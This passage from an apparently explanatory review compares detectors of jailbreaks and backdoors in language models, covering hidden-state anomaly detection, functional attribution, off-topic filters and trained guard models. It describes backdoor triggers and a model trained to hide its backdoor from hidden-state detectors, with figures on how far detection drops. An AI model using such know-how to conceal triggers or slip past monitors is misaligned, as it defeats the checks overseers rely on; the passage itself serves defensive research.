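Like image detectors, filters that use a separate text encoder depend on how hard that encoder is to manipulate. Their performance already drops sharply on unfamiliar datasets when nobody is trying to evade them, so there is little reason to expect them to work well against an attacker.

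### Hidden states far from those of normal prompts

A detector can also store only normal prompts and flag any prompt that is far from them. It can miss jailbreaks if it uses hidden states from only the language model's late layers, where jailbreaks tend to lie among harmless prompts.

Researchers use this approach in mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag outputs that a model produces through an abnormal internal process, even if the outputs look normal. They usually test it on backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained into the model to appear only when the input contains a trigger.

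*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares several detectors on language models with backdoors. The one closest to plain neighbour distance, which the comparison leaves out, is TED, an earlier method that tracks neighbour ranks from layer to layer. The table gives AUROCs measured after the backdoor had become reliable.

| | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
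|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase as trigger, Gemma 2B | 94.3% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Fixed phrase as trigger, Llama 8B | 97.3% | 97.4% | 83.0% | 99.2% |
| Trigger that depends on context | 55.4% | 58.1% | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| Model trained to hide the backdoor | 66.0% | 85.3% | 91.0% | 100% |

The global detectors do well when the trigger is a fixed phrase but are close to chance when it depends on context, here the user's profession. TED is better than the two Mahalanobis methods in both harder tests, though it is clearly worse on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last row is for a model trained to give triggered prompts hidden states like those of normal prompts, which reduces the AUROC of all three detectors.

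Functional attribution, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose, also compares each query with a stored set of trusted examples, but it compares changes in loss instead of distances between features. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the losses on the query and the trusted examples change. If they rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. A low average correlation makes the query suspicious. Cohen and colleagues' influence functions are based on a similar idea.

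The method needs many runs of the model and gradient calculations, so it is much slower than measuring hidden states that the model computes anyway. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a fast hidden-state detector with a low threshold, then applying their own method only to the prompts it flags. But a backdoored prompt that the fast detector misses would then never reach the better one.

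Neighbour distance does help in their experiments on image classifiers. When the program could examine a whole batch of inputs at once, they used the correlations to place similar inputs together and scored each input by its distance to its nearest neighbours. This raised the average from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 means every attack fails with no loss of accuracy. They attribute part of the gain to similarity among the backdoored inputs in the batch.

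The same designs can detect OOD text that isn't an attack, such as a question about cooking sent to a bank's assistant. Barkley and colleagues' detectors did this for requests to a virtual assistant. *Conversational Context Classification* (Pan, 2026) used a one-class support vector machine on the hidden states of two small language models to flag prompts unrelated to AI. Several layers gave very good results, but the test had only 20 prompts, half of them off-topic, so some of the dozens of layers could have done well by luck.

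This kind of detector can keep an assistant on topic, but it isn't a safety filter, because it may accept a harmful request about banking and reject a harmless one about cooking. Qiu and Li mention T3, another 2026 method, which applies OOD detection to safety by modelling acceptable prompts in general. The stored set for such a method has to cover everything users may reasonably ask, which is far more varied than photographs of one factory product.

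### Comparison with trained guard models

A trained guard model is a language model or smaller classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise harmful prompts or answers. The available comparisons favour neighbour methods, but all of them come from people proposing a rival to guard models. Chang and colleagues' lead over Llama Guard 4 is also partly due to their own use of a language model. Zhang and colleagues list Constitutional Classifiers, trained guards whose developers report thousands of hours of attempted attacks, but don't include them among the seven rivals they tested. The English store caught only 3.3% of harmful requests on Aegis, which is strong evidence against relying on stored attacks alone when harmful requests are varied.

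| | After a new attack | Work per prompt | What a reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks | add it to the store | encoding and 14 million multiplications | the closest known attack |
| Prototypes | recompute the clusters | encoding and at most 24 comparisons | the closest cluster |
| Neighbour ranks | often nothing, since it stores no jailbreaks | 1,600 comparisons per layer | a rank for each layer |
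| Trained guard | retrain and test again | a run of the guard model | a label, sometimes a category |

The clearest advantage of storing known attacks is that the filter can be updated quickly. An operator can add an attack within minutes of discovering it, and the filter will block close copies from the next query on. A trained guard may already recognise a new attack that broadly resembles its training examples, but if it misses the attack, correcting the guard takes longer. After adding many attacks to the store, the operator should also check the false-alarm rate and raise the threshold if necessary.

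A trained guard can take less computation than a neighbour filter. The filter's 13,811 stored vectors occupy only about 57 MB, and searching them takes little work compared with encoding the prompt. But its encoder, BGE-M3, has about 570 million parameters, while one version of PromptGuard has only 86 million. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion, takes much more computation than either. Neighbour ranks need no separate encoder, since the protected model computes the hidden states anyway, but customers who reach a model only through a company's interface can't obtain those states.

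A store of attacks also gives the best explanations, because a reviewer can compare the blocked prompt with the stored attack it matched. If the stored entry is bad, the reviewer can delete it. A prototype is an average of many prompts, so it has no text to read, although the program could show the examples nearest to it. A list of 32 ranks would mean little to most reviewers.

Evidence from actual use would be more useful than further benchmarks. Alanova and colleagues say that a trial on live traffic is needed to show how their filter copes with delays, costs and changing attacks. They also say that SPIRE, a detector of prompt injections by semantic matching that the company ActiveFence described in 2025, still needs manual curation.

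They recommend their filter only as a first line of defence. An operator could use a strict threshold to block near-copies of known attacks and send everything else to a trained guard. False alarms from the two filters add up, so if each flags 1% of harmless prompts, together they flag up to 2%.
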